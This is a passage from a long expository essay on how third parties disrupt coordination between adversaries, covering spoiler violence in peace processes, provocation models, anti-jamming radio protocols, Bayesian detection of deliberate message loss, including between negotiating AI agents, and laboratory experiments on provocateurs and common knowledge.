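| Strong partner | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Weak partner | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

One attack is enough to end the deal with a strong partner. If each attack is independent evidence, a weak partner stays credible after four attacks but not after a fifth. The table also shows why a strong partner can gain from a quiet month, since calm is evidence of good faith only when the partner could have allowed violence.

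North will often be unsure how strong South is. If North thinks a trustworthy South is equally likely to be strong or weak, an attack lowers its trust to 0.58, which is still enough for the deal. A South that wants the deal therefore benefits from being thought weak when an attack happens. But South can't just claim to be weak, because an untrustworthy South would make the same claim. North needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an election result or the size of South's police force.

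### The Israeli–Palestinian test

Kydd and Walter apply the model to Hamas, the Islamist movement that opposed the peace process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) under Yasser Arafat. Between 1993 and 2001, Hamas concentrated its attacks around four agreements and two rounds of elections. Its bombings in 1993 and 1994 did not stop the talks. Many Israelis thought Arafat was too weak to prevent violence, and in 1994 only 35% believed the PLO could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho.

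In January 1996 Arafat won 88% of the vote in the first Palestinian election, with the largest turnout in Gaza, where Hamas was based, so he now looked strong. When Hamas began its most sustained campaign of attacks to date a month later, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and the Labor government lost the May election to Benjamin Netanyahu, who slowed the process down. Ten more attacks in 1998 did not prevent the Wye agreement. By then Arafat had made greater efforts against Hamas, and the agreement tied Israeli withdrawals to Palestinian security measures that the CIA would monitor, so Israel could check whether he was trying.

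The sequence fits the model but is a weak test of it. It covers one conflict and a handful of episodes, and several things changed at once. The 1996 attacks were heavier than earlier ones, so they might have hurt Labor even if Israelis had thought Arafat was weak. The 2001 election came after the failure of the Camp David talks and the start of the second Palestinian uprising, and Kydd and Walter do not hold Hamas solely responsible for the result. Polls about support for the talks also do not measure whether Israelis thought Arafat was unwilling or unable to stop the attacks.

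Some observers attribute the 1996 attacks to revenge for Israel's assassination of a Hamas bomb-maker. Kydd and Walter reply that, in data from 1991 to 1995, Israel retaliated for Palestinian violence but the Palestinian side did not retaliate for Israeli violence. Those data end before the 1996 attacks, so they make revenge less plausible but don't rule it out.

Violence can also follow a deal when no one is trying to create mistrust. *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) models an armed movement with a moderate and an extreme faction. When a government offers concessions, the moderates accept and disarm, leaving the extremists in control of the movement. The extremists value victory more, so they put more of the movement's resources into violence to defeat the government. This change in leadership alone can make the movement more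 violent.

In this model, moderates who have disarmed help the government against their former comrades, and they can withhold that help if the government breaks its promises. A poor record of stopping attacks can therefore mean that the moderates think the government has cheated them. North would have to consider this explanation, along with weakness and bad faith, before drawing conclusions from an attack. Bueno de Mesquita reads Kydd and Walter as predicting that violence rises only while negotiations last, whereas in his model the extremists can remain in control long after the deal.

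### How a known enemy's words can cause a conflict

In the Kydd–Walter model, an attack is informative because the partner might have stopped it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the disruptor only has to speak in public. Everyone knows what he wants, and sending his message requires no sacrifice, which economists call cheap talk, so it is surprising that anyone pays attention to him.

Two countries, A and B, each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action. If both are peaceful, each gets 0. A country that is peaceful while the other is aggressive loses d. An aggressive country loses c, an amount only it knows, and gains μ if the other is peaceful. If q is the probability that the other country will be aggressive, aggression is at least as good as peace when c is at most μ + (d − μ)q.

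When d is larger than μ, the fear of being caught unprepared matters more than the chance to get ahead, so aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When d is smaller than μ, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

Suppose that μ is 2, d is 6 and each country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A country with a cost below 2 is always aggressive, one with a cost above 6 is always peaceful, and one in between wants to do what the other does. A country with a cost slightly above 2 is aggressive in case it faces one that is always aggressive, which gives a country with a slightly higher cost reason to worry, and so on. Similarly, a country with a cost slightly below 6 is peaceful because the other may be one that is always peaceful,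 which reassures a country with a slightly lower cost. The two effects meet at a cost of 3.33, below which countries are aggressive and above which they are peaceful. Each country is therefore aggressive with probability 1/3, and both are peaceful about 44% of the time.

The game also has a third player, an extremist inside country A who knows A's cost. He wants A to be aggressive, and he wants B to be peaceful whatever A does. He can make a provocative public statement or keep quiet.

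With the numbers above, the outsider provokes only if A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. In this range A would stay peaceful if he kept quiet, but will turn aggressive if it expects B to. When B hears the provocation, it infers that A is in this range and is about to become aggressive. B then becomes aggressive too if its own cost is 6 or less, which has a probability of 0.6. A knows this, so it prefers aggression at any cost up to 2 + 4 × 0.6, or 4.4. Both sides' expectations are therefore correct.

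A provocation makes B more hostile, which the extremist dislikes, so he sends one only when it will push A into aggression. This timing gives his message force even if B doesn't trust him, as long as B knows what he wants and that he understands A. A learns nothing from him about its own cost, but it has to respond because B will.

The extremist's silence also does harm. When there is no provocation, B learns that A is not one of the wavering countries that would have stayed peaceful without the extremist. The remaining types of A are more aggressive on average, so B is aggressive with probability 0.35 instead of 0.33. Overall, both countries are peaceful in 36 cases out of 100 instead of 44, and both are aggressive in 18 instead of 11. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the extremist's presence leaves every type of country worse off, including the most hawkish. He gains only when he turns A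 from peace to aggression.

### Why the two sides don't just ignore him

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that the targets of terrorism can always defeat it by refusing to respond as the terrorists wish. Baliga and Sjöström agree that there is an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the extremist. But once both sides expect a reaction, a side that holds back alone makes itself worse off.

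The two sides could try to agree on restraint after the provocation. But B always prefers A to be peaceful, even when B intends to be aggressive, so B's appeal for calm reveals nothing about its intentions. Such appeals can be more informative in the stand-down game, because a side that stays armed gains nothing if the other disarms. Restraint can also make a leader look weak. Suppose B's leader gains popularity worth R by responding aggressively to a provocation. If R is larger than d − μ (4 in the example), then under some technical conditions the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the extremist disappears.

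If aggression deters, a hawkish extremist has no influence. Any message that makes B more hostile also makes A more likely to back down, which he doesn't want. He would therefore always send whatever message keeps B calmest, so his messages carry no information. A dovish extremist can influence events in this case. Staging something like a peace rally signals that A will back down, which makes B more aggressive. The effect on the chance of peace is unclear.

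The most important assumption is therefore whether toughness frightens the other side or deters it. The provocation equilibrium still exists if there is a small chance that B will back down when provoked, but not if that chance is large. Baliga and Sjöström point out that people disagreed about the effect of toughness throughout the Cold War.

An extremist who doesn't know A's cost can misjudge, so that B turns hostile while A stays peaceful. He is more likely to gain from a provocation when tensions are already high. A second provocateur in country B need not make things worse, because A learns something about B from whether he provokes or stays silent, and this can make A harder to provoke.

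Baliga and Sjöström's main example is the 2008 attack on Mumbai. They say that militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, seemed to be inflaming the conflict with India at a time when President Zardari wanted better relations. Indian officials distinguished between Pakistan's civilian government and the ISI, so the provocation did not depend on India confusing the two. On their theory, the attack was even some evidence that Pakistan's leaders were not committed hawks, since the ISI would not have needed to provoke India if it thought they were. Kydd and Walter would expect an attack to lower India's trust in Pakistan's leaders if India thought they could have stopped it. The two theories can therefore predict the same hostile response while predicting opposite changes in India's beliefs about Pakistan's leaders.

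### Later models and the limits of all of them

*Fomenting conflict* (Szydlowski, 2024) models two parties who fight until one gives up. An outside sender who wants the fighting to continue releases information about their relative strength, alternating small amounts of good and bad news about each party so that neither looks too strong. This can fail, because news that encourages one side to fight on discourages the other, and the conflict may end early. A sender who favours one party wants the conflict to end early and releases information that ends it at once.

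A disruptor can also use the two sides' own peace messages. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) extends Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on mistrust to compare private back-channels with public diplomacy. According to the paper, the better choice depends on how the public interprets rare, conspicuous signals of reconciliation. A peace message that leaks and then fails can lock both sides into conflict, so a disruptor may do more damage by publishing an overture than by destroying it.

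| | What creates the doubt | Does the outsider need the channel? | What protects the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein | A message fails by accident | No outsider is needed | A short exchange with an agreed end |
| Kydd and Walter | An attack that the partner may have allowed | No | High initial trust, or a partner known to be weak |
| Baliga and Sjöström | A public provocation that predicts aggression | No | A belief that toughness deters |

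*Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives a general definition of such an act. A provocation-enabling action leaves the physical situation unchanged but makes another party see a situation it had judged stable as unstable, and at least one of that party's tempting responses would please the provoker. The definition does not require the party to respond. In the valley, a speech by the group in the hills could meet this definition even if every radio worked perfectly.

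These models show that mistrust can follow from reasonable beliefs, but they don't show which beliefs people hold. If a trustworthy South lets an attack through with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, North's trust falls to 0.54 and the deal survives. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the same provocation can have a large effect or none, depending on whether each side expects the other to react. *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2025) found in a laboratory experiment that third parties did not send messages strategically, although hawkish messages still made hawkish choices more likely.

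All of the accounts of extremists above are compatible with an increase in violence after a peace deal. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each side believed just before and after the violence, including whether it thought its partner could have prevented the attack and how it expected the partner to respond.

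## Outlasting a jammer and telling deliberate loss from accident

In the proofs about the coordinated attack problem, an enemy can block messages forever without running out of resources. A real jammer has limited energy and money. Computer scientists who study jamming ask how two sides can exploit that limit, even when neither side knows how large it is.

### What a slot costs

*A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense*, by King, Pettie and colleagues, describes a model in which Alice wants to send Bob a message by radio and Carol wants to stop her. Time is divided into short slots. Sending, listening or jamming uses one unit of energy per slot, and staying idle uses none. Small battery-powered sensors work roughly like this. One popular type draws 38 milliwatts to send, 35 milliwatts to listen and about 15 microwatts to sleep. In the valley, Alice is North announcing the hour, Bob is South,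 and Carol is the group in the hills.

The obvious method favours the jammer, Carol. Alice sends the message in every even slot, and Bob uses the odd slots to ask for it again until he has it. If Carol jams Alice's first T attempts, Alice and Bob each use their radios for 2T + 2 slots, more than twice as many as Carol. If all three have similar batteries, Alice and Bob run out first. Any method without random choices has this weakness to some degree, because Carol can work out in advance when the pair will use the channel. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *(Near) Optimal Resource-Competitive Broadcast with Jamming*, note that she can force them to use their radios for T + 1 slots.

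### Why random timing makes jamming expensive

King and colleagues' procedure runs in rounds and is simplest when Carol cannot interfere with Bob's replies. Round i starts with a send phase of 4ⁱ slots. In each slot, Alice sends with probability 2/2ⁱ, and Bob independently listens with the same probability.

In round 5, the phase has 1,024 slots, and Alice and Bob each use any given slot with probability 1/16. Each uses about 64 slots, and on average they share four. One shared slot is enough if it isn't jammed. Nobody, including Alice and Bob, knows beforehand which slots they will share.

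If Carol jams half the slots, the chance that Bob misses every meeting is at most e⁻², or about 14%. To make failure likely, she has to jam most of the 1,024 slots, while Alice and Bob each use about 64. Watching them doesn't help her, because they choose at random in each slot, independently of earlier slots. If Alice has been quiet for the last hundred slots, she is no more likely to send in the next one.

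After the send phase, Bob has a single slot to reply. If he still hasn't received the message, he sends a "nack", short for negative acknowledgement, while Alice listens. If she hears a nack or noise, they begin the next round. If she hears nothing, Bob must have the message, so she stops.

Each send phase is four times as long as the one before, but Alice and Bob use only twice as many slots in it. If every phase had 1,024 slots, Carol could block phase after phase, and the pair's slot use would grow in proportion to hers. Because the phases grow, most of the slots each side uses are in the last phase she blocks, where she uses roughly the square of the number they do. So if Carol uses T slots altogether, Alice and Bob each expect to use a number that grows as the square root of T.

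That statement leaves out constants that matter. The procedure starts at round 2. Suppose Carol jams every slot from round 2 to round 7, spending 21,840. Alice spends about 504 in those rounds and 512 in round 8, when the message gets through with a probability of about 98%. Her total of roughly 1,000 is about a twentieth of Carol's, but about seven times the square root of 21,840. If Carol jams only round 2, she spends 16 and Alice spends about 24, so the defence does little against brief jamming.

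### When Carol can pose as Bob

The single reply slot is a weak point because Carol can send a nack in Bob's name once he has the message and has switched off. Alice then runs another full round, which takes twice the resources of the one before, while Carol uses 1 unit. Signing Bob's replies would not fix this, because Alice also treats noise as a nack, and Carol can make noise without his signature.

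King and colleagues respond by lengthening the reply phase. If Bob has no message, he must send a nack in every slot of it. Alice listens to about four of the slots, chosen at random, and stops as soon as she finds an empty one. To keep Alice going, Carol now has to fill about half the phase or more, where one nack used to be enough.

They also shift some of the work from Alice to Bob. In round 10, the send phase has about 74,000 slots, of which Alice sends in about 145 and Bob listens in about 2,050. Carol has to jam 1,024 slots to fill the reply phase, while Alice is active in only about 220 slots in the extra round.

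A longer reply phase makes an impersonator use more resources, but Bob also uses more when he really is asking for the message. Alice's and Bob's use grows at the same rate when the phase lengths and probabilities are set using the golden ratio, 1.618. The expected amount each uses then grows as T to the power 0.618.

| Carol spends | Each side spends if Carol cannot pose as Bob | Each side spends if she can |
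|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | about 5,100 |

These figures ignore the constants. Gilbert, King and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on either exponent. They also show that, without impersonation, the amount Alice expects to spend multiplied by the amount Bob expects to spend must be at least about T. If Carol spends 10,000 and Alice spends only 10, Bob has to spend at least about 1,000.

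The pair saves effort but may take a long time to finish. When Carol can pose as Bob, the time grows as T to the power 1.618, or about 3 million slots for T = 10,000. That is 27 seconds if a slot lasts 9 millionths of a second, as it can in Wi-Fi, and almost a year if a slot is a ten-second voice call. Gilbert, King and colleagues offer a faster procedure for two parties who can both prove who they are. It finishes in a time proportional to T, and the effort still grows as the square root of T, but it has a small chance of failure that the parties choose in advance.

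### What the guarantee rests on

In King and colleagues' model, the message reaches Bob with probability 1. The proofs that an unreliable channel can guarantee so little don't apply, because the model assumes that Carol will eventually run out of energy and that she can add noise to the channel but cannot make a busy channel sound empty. Silence therefore serves as a confirmation that nobody can destroy, and when Alice hears an empty slot, she knows that Bob has the message. Bob doesn't know when she hears it, though, so the two still can't rely on having finished by dawn.

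The second assumption fails outside radio. If a courier never arrives, or a computer on a network route discards packets, the recipient hears nothing. If Carol could delete Bob's nacks this way, Alice would wrongly conclude from the silence that he had the message, and she would stop sending.

The jammer's finite budget matters as much as the ratio. A jammer with mains power, or a state behind it, may outlast two field radios whatever the ratio. The ratio also assumes that jamming a slot takes about as many resources as using one. King and colleagues say the results hold if the two amounts differ by a constant factor, but a jammer that spends a thousandth as much per slot would fall behind only after a far longer contest. An earlier version of the work, King, Saia and Young's *Conflict on a Communication Channel*, puts separate dollar prices on sending, listening and blocking.

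Alice must also be able to prove that the message is hers. Otherwise Carol could simply send Bob a different one.

Carol would use much less energy if she could sense when a transmission began and jam only then. In round 5, she would jam only Alice's 64 slots instead of most of 1,024. Such reactive jamming is practical, since sensing that a channel is busy takes about a thousandth of the power needed to listen to a message. King and colleagues counter it by having other people send routine traffic at random times. Carol then has to read part of each message to learn whether it is Alice's, which takes about as much energy as jamming it. In their proof, the others are active in two-thirds of the slots. North could generate this traffic itself by having its outposts exchange weather reports all night.

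Large groups can outlast a jammer with less energy per device than a pair can. *Making Evildoers Pay* (Gilbert and Young, 2012) achieves this by letting a small share of the receivers miss the message. In the simplest case, the energy each device uses grows as the cube root of the energy the jammer uses, so if the jammer uses 10,000 units, each device uses about 22, ignoring constant factors. This works for a field of sensors but suits a stand-down less well, because an outpost that never got the order and opens fire looks exactly like a deliberate breach.

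### How long a jammer can hold things up

North and South may care more about delay than about their batteries. In *Of Malicious Motes and Suspicious Sensors*, Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport (2006) calculated how long an adversary with a fixed number of broadcasts, β, can delay two parties who don't know β. Their adversary, Collin, can drown out a message with noise or replace it with a fake.

If Alice and Bob knew β, they could send each message 2β + 1 times and trust the majority. Since they don't, they have to use silence, which Collin cannot fake. In one procedure in the paper, Alice broadcasts to send a 1 and stays quiet to send a 0. If Collin broadcasts during her silence, she vetoes the bit in the next round, which is reserved for vetoes, and they start it again. If the veto round is quiet, Bob accepts the bit. Collin can spoil a bit with one broadcast, either by breaking Alice's silence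 or by faking a veto, and the pair loses two rounds each time.

No other procedure does much better. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport prove that Collin can always cause a delay of at least 2β + (log₂ V)/2 rounds, where V is the number of different messages that Alice or Bob might want to send. If Collin has 100 broadcasts and there are 1,024 possible messages, the delay is at least 205 rounds. Collin can make two different messages look alike by filling in a silence in one case or the other. He needs to broadcast in at most one of the two cases in any round, so in at least one case he can do this by broadcasting in no more than half the rounds.

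The second term remains even when β is zero. Alice and Bob have to guard against Collin even if he never transmits, so longer messages still take longer to send. If Alice and Bob can authenticate their messages, the exchange takes β + 1 rounds, and each of Collin's broadcasts again causes one round of delay. In the 2008 journal version, the same three authors find that adversaries can also do better than simple jamming when a whole network has to choose a leader or reach a joint decision.

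A jammer has reason to broadcast sparingly, because constant jamming drains its energy and helps honest devices notice, locate and destroy it.

### Jammers with a limited share of the time

A solar-powered jammer never runs out of energy permanently, but it cannot jam continuously. *AntiJam* (Richa, Scheideler and colleagues, 2010) therefore limits the share of time the jammer can jam, not the total. In any window longer than some threshold, it can block any slots it chooses, up to a fraction 1 − ε of them. Like the strongest version of Carol, this jammer can sense whether the channel is busy before deciding whether to jam.

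In Richa and colleagues' protocol, each device raises its chance of sending when it finds the channel idle and lowers it when it hears another device's message. It mostly ignores noise, which is all the jammer can add, so the jammer has little influence on how often the devices try to send. Richa and colleagues prove that the devices use a constant share of the unjammed time for successful messages. In their simulations, the ordinary Wi-Fi protocol delivered almost nothing under the same attack.

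The constant can be tiny because it shrinks exponentially with 1/ε², which is 4 for a jammer that blocks half the time and 100 for one that blocks nine-tenths. Under heavy jamming, the theorem guarantees that some messages get through but gives very little assurance that they arrive by a deadline such as dawn.

Being able to hear noise helps here too. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution* (2024), devices that can detect a collision can use a constant share of the unjammed slots, however much the adversary jams, while for other devices the share falls with the logarithm of the number of devices. *Fully Energy-Efficient Randomized Backoff* (Bender, Fineman and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that reaches a constant share with only a few uses of the radio per message, a number that grows very slowly with the number of messages and jammed slots.

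### One lost confirmation, and three

None of these procedures requires Alice to know why a slot is noisy, since she tries again either way. North's commander has to decide more than whether to resend, because a disruptor who stops one message may have planned a second move, and an unanswered offer may look like a refusal.

Suppose accidents lose 5% of messages, a disruptor stops 90% of the messages it targets, and North starts by putting the chance of a disruptor at 1%. South has promised a confirmation every hour, and for now North is sure that South is sending them. If one fails to arrive, that loss is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely with a disruptor who targets confirmations as without one. The odds against a disruptor were 99 to 1 and are now 99 to 18, so the chance that there is one is 18/117, or about 15%.

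If the next two confirmations also fail, the factor becomes 18³, or 5,832. The odds are then 5,832 to 99 in favour of a disruptor, a chance of about 98%.

A persistent disruptor is therefore easier to find than one who strikes once. If the group in the hills stops only the confirmation that matters, North puts the chance that a disruptor is at work at 15%, however many confirmations arrived before the loss. A disruptor can also hide by targeting one confirmation in ten at random. The overall loss rate then rises only from 5% to 13.5%, and three losses in a row bring North's estimate to about 17%.

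### When accidents come in bursts

The 98% figure assumes that accidental losses are independent, but losses in a storm are not. Suppose accidents still lose 5% of messages overall, but after one accidental loss the next message fails with probability 1/2. The probability of three accidental losses in a row is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80, instead of 1 in 8,000. The table shows how likely a disruptor is after each run of losses, including a case where bad weather lasts longer.

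| Confirmations lost in a row | Accidents independent | Next one fails with probability 1/2 | Next one fails with probability 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 98% | 37% | 19% |

In the last column, two further losses tell North almost nothing, since a single storm explains all three.

The same assumption determines how often a simple alarm goes off without an attack. If North raises the alarm after missing three hourly confirmations in a row, independent accidents will set it off about once a year. Accidents from the middle column will set it off about once a week, and a commander who gets a false alarm every week will probably stop paying attention. The alarm also misses some attacks, because a disruptor who tries to stop three confirmations in a row fails to stop at least one of them 27% of the time.

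Waiting between attempts helps tell deliberate loss from accident, because one storm could cause three losses in three hours but not three losses on three separate clear days. The disruptor can make this difficult by striking close to the deadline, when there is little time to wait.

### Noise, weak signals and congestion

A radio operator can use more evidence than the number of missing messages. But Richa and colleagues note that jamming has proved hard to detect with simple methods based on signal strength, whether the channel is busy, or the share of packets delivered.

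Each of these measurements can have an innocent explanation. A flat battery at South could cause a low delivery rate, and a busy neighbour could cause a strong signal. Considering the measurements together rules out more of these explanations than considering any one alone.

| Signal at North's receiver | Messages delivered | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most | A working link |
| Weak | Few | Distance, terrain, a failing battery or no transmission at all |
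| Strong | Few | Jamming, congestion or a faulty transmitter nearby |

The last row rules out a weak link but not accidental interference, which can be as damaging as jamming. North can check whether its own traffic is the cause by asking its outposts to stop transmitting for a few minutes. If the noise persists, the cause lies elsewhere, but it could still be a third party's broken equipment. In the models of King and colleagues and of Richa and colleagues, a listener can tell that a slot is noisy but not what caused the noise.

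A jammer can also look for signs that its victims have noticed. *Helper-Friendly Latency-Bounded Mitigation Strategies against Reactive Jamming Adversaries* (2025) models a jammer called Dave who attacks Alice's frequency while monitoring the others. If the energy on Alice's frequency changes unusually, Dave suspects a countermeasure and starts jamming another frequency at random. If the change is on a different frequency, he jams that one. Moving to a backup frequency the moment the main one fails could therefore show the jammer where the backup is. The paper concludes that a countermeasure should be designed so that the jammer is unlikely to notice it and keeps wasting energy on the old frequency.

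### Signs an AI agent could check

When two AI agents negotiate over a network and a message disappears, the sender sees only that no reply came in time. It cannot listen for noise, but it can keep a complete record of what it sent and received and test that record for patterns that accidents rarely produce.

One sign of deliberate loss is that it depends on content. Suppose South's agent sends 1,000 messages, 40 of them confirmations, over a link that loses 5% by accident, and a hostile relay also discards some confirmations but no other messages. If 60 messages go missing instead of the expected 50, the total could easily be accidental, since accidents alone would lose at least 60 about one time in twelve. But if 10 of the missing messages are confirmations, accident is a much less likely explanation. Accidents would take about 2 confirmations on average, and independent accidents would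 take 10 or more only about once in 50,000 trials. Bursts of accidental loss weaken this test less than they weaken a simple count, provided that the confirmations are scattered among the other messages, because a storm drops messages regardless of their content.

Loss that depends on timing gives a similar clue. Suppose that 3 of the last month's 720 hourly check-ins failed, and that the one due just before the stand-down also fails. The probability of an accidental failure in that hour is about 0.4%, so the failure is 216 times as likely if a disruptor targets that hour and succeeds 90% of the time. From the same 1% starting point, the probability of a disruptor rises to about 69%, compared with 15% on the line that loses one message in twenty, so a single attack is easier to recognise on a more reliable line. But the agents have to name the decisive hour in advance, because almost any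 failure can seem well timed afterwards.

The first pattern appears when a disruptor chooses messages by their content, which encryption prevents. The disruptor can still choose by length and timing, but South's agent can hide these too by sending ten messages of equal length at random times, only one of which carries its answer. North's agent finds the answer when it decrypts them. A disruptor who strikes one of the ten now stops the real answer with a probability of 9% instead of 90%. To be reasonably sure of stopping it, the disruptor must strike at all ten, which leaves North with ten losses to explain instead of one. Over a link with long bursts, as in the last column of the earlier table, even ten losses in a row raise the chance of a disruptor only to about 34%, so the agents should spread the messages over a longer period than a typical outage. King and colleagues' camouflage works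 on the same principle: a disruptor who can't tell which message matters has to use more resources and reveal itself more often.

A harmless test message such as "are you there?" is evidence of a working line only if the disruptor cannot recognise it as a test. Otherwise the disruptor lets every test through and both agents wrongly conclude that the line is safe.

If messages are numbered and North's agent receives 15 and then 17, it knows that 16 is missing. Signatures stop anyone but South from supplying a false 16. If 17 also repeats what 16 contained, North learns that South did answer and no longer has reason to suspect a refusal. Numbering can't reveal the loss of the last message, because nothing arrives after it. If the agents agree to send messages every hour, North can notice that loss too. Neither method shows who caused a loss, and South's own log is weak proof that it sent something,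 because a dishonest agent could write the entry afterwards.

Agents can also compare routes by sending each message through two unconnected networks. If copies from South's agent keep disappearing on only one network, the fault or the disruptor is there, and the other copy still delivers the answer. If both copies vanish, and accidents on the two routes are independent, the chance that a disruptor can reach both rises from 1% to about 77%. Two routes that share a cable or a data centre can fail together by accident, so losing both copies would be little more evidence of a disruptor than losing one. States have built backup lines for the same reason.

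### Interference, refusal and what the other side knows

The calculations so far assumed that South was sending. Suppose instead that North thinks there is a one in ten chance that South has decided to refuse and will not answer. Otherwise South is willing and answers every request. Accidents and the disruptor behave as in the first example, with accidents independent of one another.

| What North observes | South refused | A disruptor stopped the answers | Accidents stopped the answers |
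|---|---|---|---|
| One request unanswered | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| Three requests unanswered | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

Three missing confirmations were strong evidence of a disruptor when North knew that South had sent them. When North doesn't know that, they are even stronger evidence of a refusal, because if South is refusing, it is silent every time, and a refusal was ten times as likely as a disruptor to begin with. North needs evidence other than silence to tell a disruptor from a refusal.

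If North hears three bursts of noise where South's answers should have been, somebody or something was transmitting. A jammer who does not know South's decision makes the same noise whether or not South refused, so North's confidence that South is willing stays at 90% instead of falling to 6%. This holds only if South would not jam its own answers to hide a refusal. South gains nothing by doing so in the stand-down game, but a party that wants to wreck the talks without taking the blame might. A copy of the answer that arrives by another route is better evidence because it shows what South decided.

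North can have strong evidence of jamming and still not know what to do at dawn. Under the rule from the earlier example, South stands down as soon as it receives North's announcement, and North waits for South's confirmation. Here, North hears noise instead. If the jammer let the announcement through, South is about to stand down alone and North should join it. If the jammer blocked the announcement too, South is still armed and North would be exposed if it stood down. North cannot tell which happened, because only the receiving end of a radio link detects noise, and the jammer may block the two ends at different times.

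South has a similar problem, since it may have sent its yes and noticed nothing wrong. Even if it suspects jamming, it doesn't know whether North heard noise or silence, or whether North took the silence for a refusal. North may have correctly concluded that South is willing and that an outsider blocked the answer, but it can't tell South this while the outsider is still jamming the channel. Meanwhile, South may believe North has given up on the deal and be preparing for that.

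## Experiments with people and with AI agents

North can use calculations like these to work out what it should conclude from a silence or a provocation. Experimenters have put people, and more recently AI agents, into games much like the stand-down game and observed what the players did when an outsider spoke, when only some of them received information, or when software changed their messages.

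### A provocateur in the laboratory

Evdokimov and Garfagnini based their experiment on Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which an extremist can start a conflict just by speaking in public. They ran it with 200 people at a university in Mexico City. In each round, the software matched two players at random, and each chose a hawkish or a dovish action, labeled only A and B on the screen.

Two doves earned 95 points each, and a dove who faced a hawk earned 10. A hawk earned 95 against another hawk or 105 against a dove, minus a private cost that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. A player with a cost below 10 did best as a hawk whatever the other did, and one with a cost above 85 did best as a dove. A player had a 79% chance of drawing a cost in between, and then did best by matching the other player. If q is the probability that the other player is a hawk, being a hawk is the better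 choice when the cost is below 10 + 75q. In the game's only equilibrium this cutoff is 47.5, so each player is a hawk half the time.

In the first half of the experiment, 101 people played this game with no third party, 53 played a version with a provocateur, and 46 played one with a peacemaker. The third party learned the first player's cost and sent both players a public message, A or B, before they chose. The provocateur earned most when the first player was hawkish and the second dovish, and the peacemaker earned most when both were dovish. Everybody knew the third party's payoffs.

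In theory, players should ignore the peacemaker. He wants peace whatever the first player's cost is, so he would always send the dovish message, and the players would learn nothing from it. The provocateur should send the hawkish message only when the first player's cost is in a middle range, which happens about 11% of the time, and both players should then turn hawkish.

The people who played the third party did not behave this way. About half of the provocateurs' messages and 9% of the peacemakers' were hawkish, and neither group's messages depended noticeably on the cost the sender had seen. The messages therefore contained no information about the first player, but the players followed them anyway.

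| What the players saw | Share of hawkish choices |
|---|---|
| No third party | 36% |
| Hawkish message from a provocateur | 46% |
| Dovish message from a provocateur | 23% |
| Hawkish message from a peacemaker | 57% |
| Dovish message from a peacemaker | 15% |

The figures are adjusted for the players' costs. After a dovish message, the sender's identity made no statistically significant difference. The 57% is a rough estimate, because peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages out of 168.

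Averaged over all messages, a peacemaker's presence cut hawkish choices from 36% to 19%, while a provocateur's left them almost unchanged at 34%. The provocateur did not increase hawkish choices on average because half of his messages were calming. A provocateur who sent only hawkish messages might have increased them, although Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that players might respond less to a provocateur they saw as more biased.

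Their explanation comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist who studied how people coordinate without talking. A public suggestion can draw both players' attention to the same action, and a player who expects the other to follow it has reason to follow it too. The results roughly fit this explanation. After a provocateur's hawkish message, the other player is hawkish with probability 0.46. A hawkish choice is then the better reply for any player whose cost is at most about 44.5, and 47% of players have a cost that low. After his dovish message, the probability is 0.23, and a hawkish choice is the better reply for 29% of players. In each case the players came close to the best reply to what the others were doing.

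In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provocateur has to understand the country he provokes and choose his moment well. In the laboratory he needed neither skill. That is bad news for the two sides, but it also means that a friendly outsider with no power and no private information can make peace more likely just by recommending it in public.

The peacemaker's good effect may not last. In the second half of the experiment, people who had already played 12 paid rounds without a third party met one for the first time. They still followed the provocateur, making hawkish choices 49% of the time after a hawkish message and 37% after a dovish one. With a peacemaker, the shares were 30% and 29%, so his messages now made almost no difference, though this estimate again depends on very few hawkish messages.

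The stakes were also small, with an average payment of about 14 US dollars. The third party could only name one of the two actions, so players could easily read his message as advice, unlike a mortar attack. He also spoke in his own name and corrupted neither the channel nor the two players.

### Loudspeakers, messengers and mediators

Evdokimov and Garfagnini point out that in theory the provocateur has influence only because both players hear him. If he spoke to the second player privately, he would always say whatever kept that player dovish, so the second player would ignore him and the first player would have no reason to react. Evdokimov and Garfagnini did not test private messages.

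Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes a 2014 study in which Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker compared public and private information. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they would receive only if the partner chose the same. The researchers varied how the two learned what they could earn. In one version, a loudspeaker announced it to both, which made it common knowledge. In another, a messenger told both, which made it shared knowledge but not common knowledge. In a third, each learned it separately and did not know what the other had heard.

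More people took the risk of working together after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other two versions. The profits and what each participant knew about them were the same in all three versions, which differed only in what participants knew about each other's knowledge.

When a disruptor blocks South's confirmation, North is roughly in the position of the people who learned the profits separately, because it knows about the offer but not whether South does. If the confirmation arrives, North is closer to the people who heard from the messenger, though the experiment suggests it would still be more reluctant to stand down than if both sides had heard the offer together. In the earlier calculation, North needs only a probability of 1/2 that South will stand down to do so itself. If commanders behave like these participants, a blocked confirmation could keep them from standing down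 even when the odds still favour it.

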